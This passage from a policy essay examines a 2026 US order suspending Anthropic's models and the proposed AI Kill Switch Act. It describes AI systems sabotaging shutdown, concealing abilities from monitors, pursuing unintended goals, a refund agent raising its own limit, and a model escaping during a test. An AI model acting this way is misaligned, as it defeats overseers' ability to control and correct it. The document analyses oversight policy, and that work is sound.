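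On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions. On 30 June it withdrew the remaining controls, and customers regained access to Fable the next day, as reported in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW, and it promised officials earlier access to some future models for testing. But the government had published no conditions for lifting the order, so outsiders can't tell which of these changes persuaded it.

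For the retailer, 18 days of emergency clerks would have cost $864,000. It could have avoided most of that by keeping a tested copy of the refund agent on one of Anthropic's older models, which still worked. Staff could then have switched within hours. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the directive matters particularly to companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model. The retailer should choose when to move to a new model and keep the old version ready for a while afterwards.

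### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a more specific power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. It would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

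These companies would need to be able to cut off individual users, stop the model from producing output and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system or moving its work to an earlier version. A supporter quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office argues that no existing law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems.

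The department could also order a company to act once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or somebody else does.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
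- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

Only the second kind requires harm. The fourth is very broad, because its examples include a system that changes its own operating rules without permission. If the retailer's agent ran on a covered model and raised its own refund limit, that would seem to qualify, and the department could send the model's developer an order. Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so the department could hardly shut down the whole model over a few refunds. But the definition leaves much to officials' judgement.

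The power is otherwise narrow. An incident must already have occurred, and discovering that users can trick a model would probably not be enough, so the government probably could not have used this bill against Fable. The bill also exempts all four kinds of incident if they happen during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore have given the department no power over that summer's best-known escape. The drafters had a text by 13 July, before either company had disclosed the break-in. They could close the gap by removing the exemption whenever a test affects someone outside it.

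A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to reply. If the department didn't reply, the request would count as denied. The company would have to obey the order in the meantime, but it could take the case to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, so a company could face the same uncertainty that Anthropic did in June.

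A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, that is about 15 times its daily revenue. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more than $20 million a day, so it might find paying the fine cheaper than switching off its only product. The government could then ask a court to enforce the order, which would take longer.

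On 26 November 2026, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which he would have to introduce it again. Its prospects may be better in the new session. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Lieu will also hold the fourth-highest Democratic post in the House. In October, Republican Representative Brett Guthrie also backed requiring kill switches, although he opposed a general pause in AI development.

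A government can also require a stop mechanism when it buys AI. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, on 23 September 2026 Oregon's governor ordered new safeguards for the state's AI purchases, including consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. Such a requirement needs no new power over developers, but it covers only the systems the state buys.

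### Should officials be able to give the order?

Anthropic objected to the June directive but wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The main argument for letting a government order a shutdown is that a company has a financial reason to delay one, even when outsiders would suffer most of the harm. A government can also stop several competitors at once, which would address Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause, at least among developers within that government's jurisdiction.

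The Kill Switch Act would let officials order a shutdown while leaving companies free to stop their own systems. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wants companies alone to control the switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). If developers stopped 70% of dangerous faults in time and officials caught half of the rest, together they would stop 85%. Whether the extra 15 percentage points justify giving officials this power depends on how many needless shutdowns they would order and how much damage those would do.

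#### What officials know

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the Fable bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said its tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that even its small model Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code.

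If Anthropic is right, the order prevented very little harm, since an attacker could have used another model. The company ran the tests itself, and it wanted the order lifted. But the government's case is hard to assess, because its letter gave no specifics about the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He referred to the department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

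In the Cruise case, by contrast, officials acted late because they hadn't seen all the evidence. Both problems are reasons to give officials better information before an emergency, through early testing and the right to demand documents. The Kill Switch Act includes the power to subpoena documents. An official who has tested a model before its release can judge a report about it much faster than one who is seeing the model for the first time.

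#### Whether the order is political

Before the June directive, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain security risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The two sides were still in court when the directive was issued, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

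None of this proves that officials were punishing Anthropic, and they lifted the order in less than three weeks. But when the government acts through a private letter to one company, outsiders can't check whether it would treat a competitor the same way. Kessler said the letter didn't need the sign-off from other departments that a licence decision normally requires.

He also said companies now know that the bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the president's June executive order. That order asks developers to share new models with the government voluntarily before release. After seeing Anthropic lose its best models for 18 days, developers may feel they have little choice but to share theirs.

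Published triggers would make favouritism easier to detect. If a stated test result led to an order against one developer, a rival with the same result could expect one too. The Kill Switch Act lists its triggers and requires a report to Congress after each order, which is a clear improvement on a private letter. But its broad definition of loss of control weakens that protection, because officials could apply it to one company's minor fault and ignore another's.

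#### Sudden loss of service

The directive also hurt people who had nothing to do with the bypass. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. The directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees too, and Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The damage would be worse if a hospital or a power company depended on the model. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they wrote the rules for shutdown mechanisms. They should have to consider it again before each order, since they can't know years in advance who will use a particular model.

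A time limit would reduce the harm from a mistaken order. Officials sometimes have to act on weak evidence, but they can gather more within days. If emergency orders had expired after 72 hours unless officials renewed them with written reasons, the Commerce Department would have had to explain by Monday evening why the Fable restrictions were still necessary. A court could then have reviewed those reasons. But a real danger may take longer than three days to confirm, so officials should be able to renew an order more than once.

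#### Copies that keep running

The June directive worked worldwide because Fable and Mythos ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. A contributor to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* (2026) objects that a kill switch can't stop copies of a model that other people run.

That objection is decisive for models that anyone can download, but many of the most capable ones are available only through their developers' services. A government can stop those, although customers may move to a foreign model. The US order did not cover Kimi K2.7, which comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and is one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws as Fable.

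A shutdown order is most useful when the model runs on servers within the government's reach and has abilities that no model elsewhere can match. Once the weights have leaked, officials can still order the developer to switch off its service, but that would mostly inconvenience legitimate customers.
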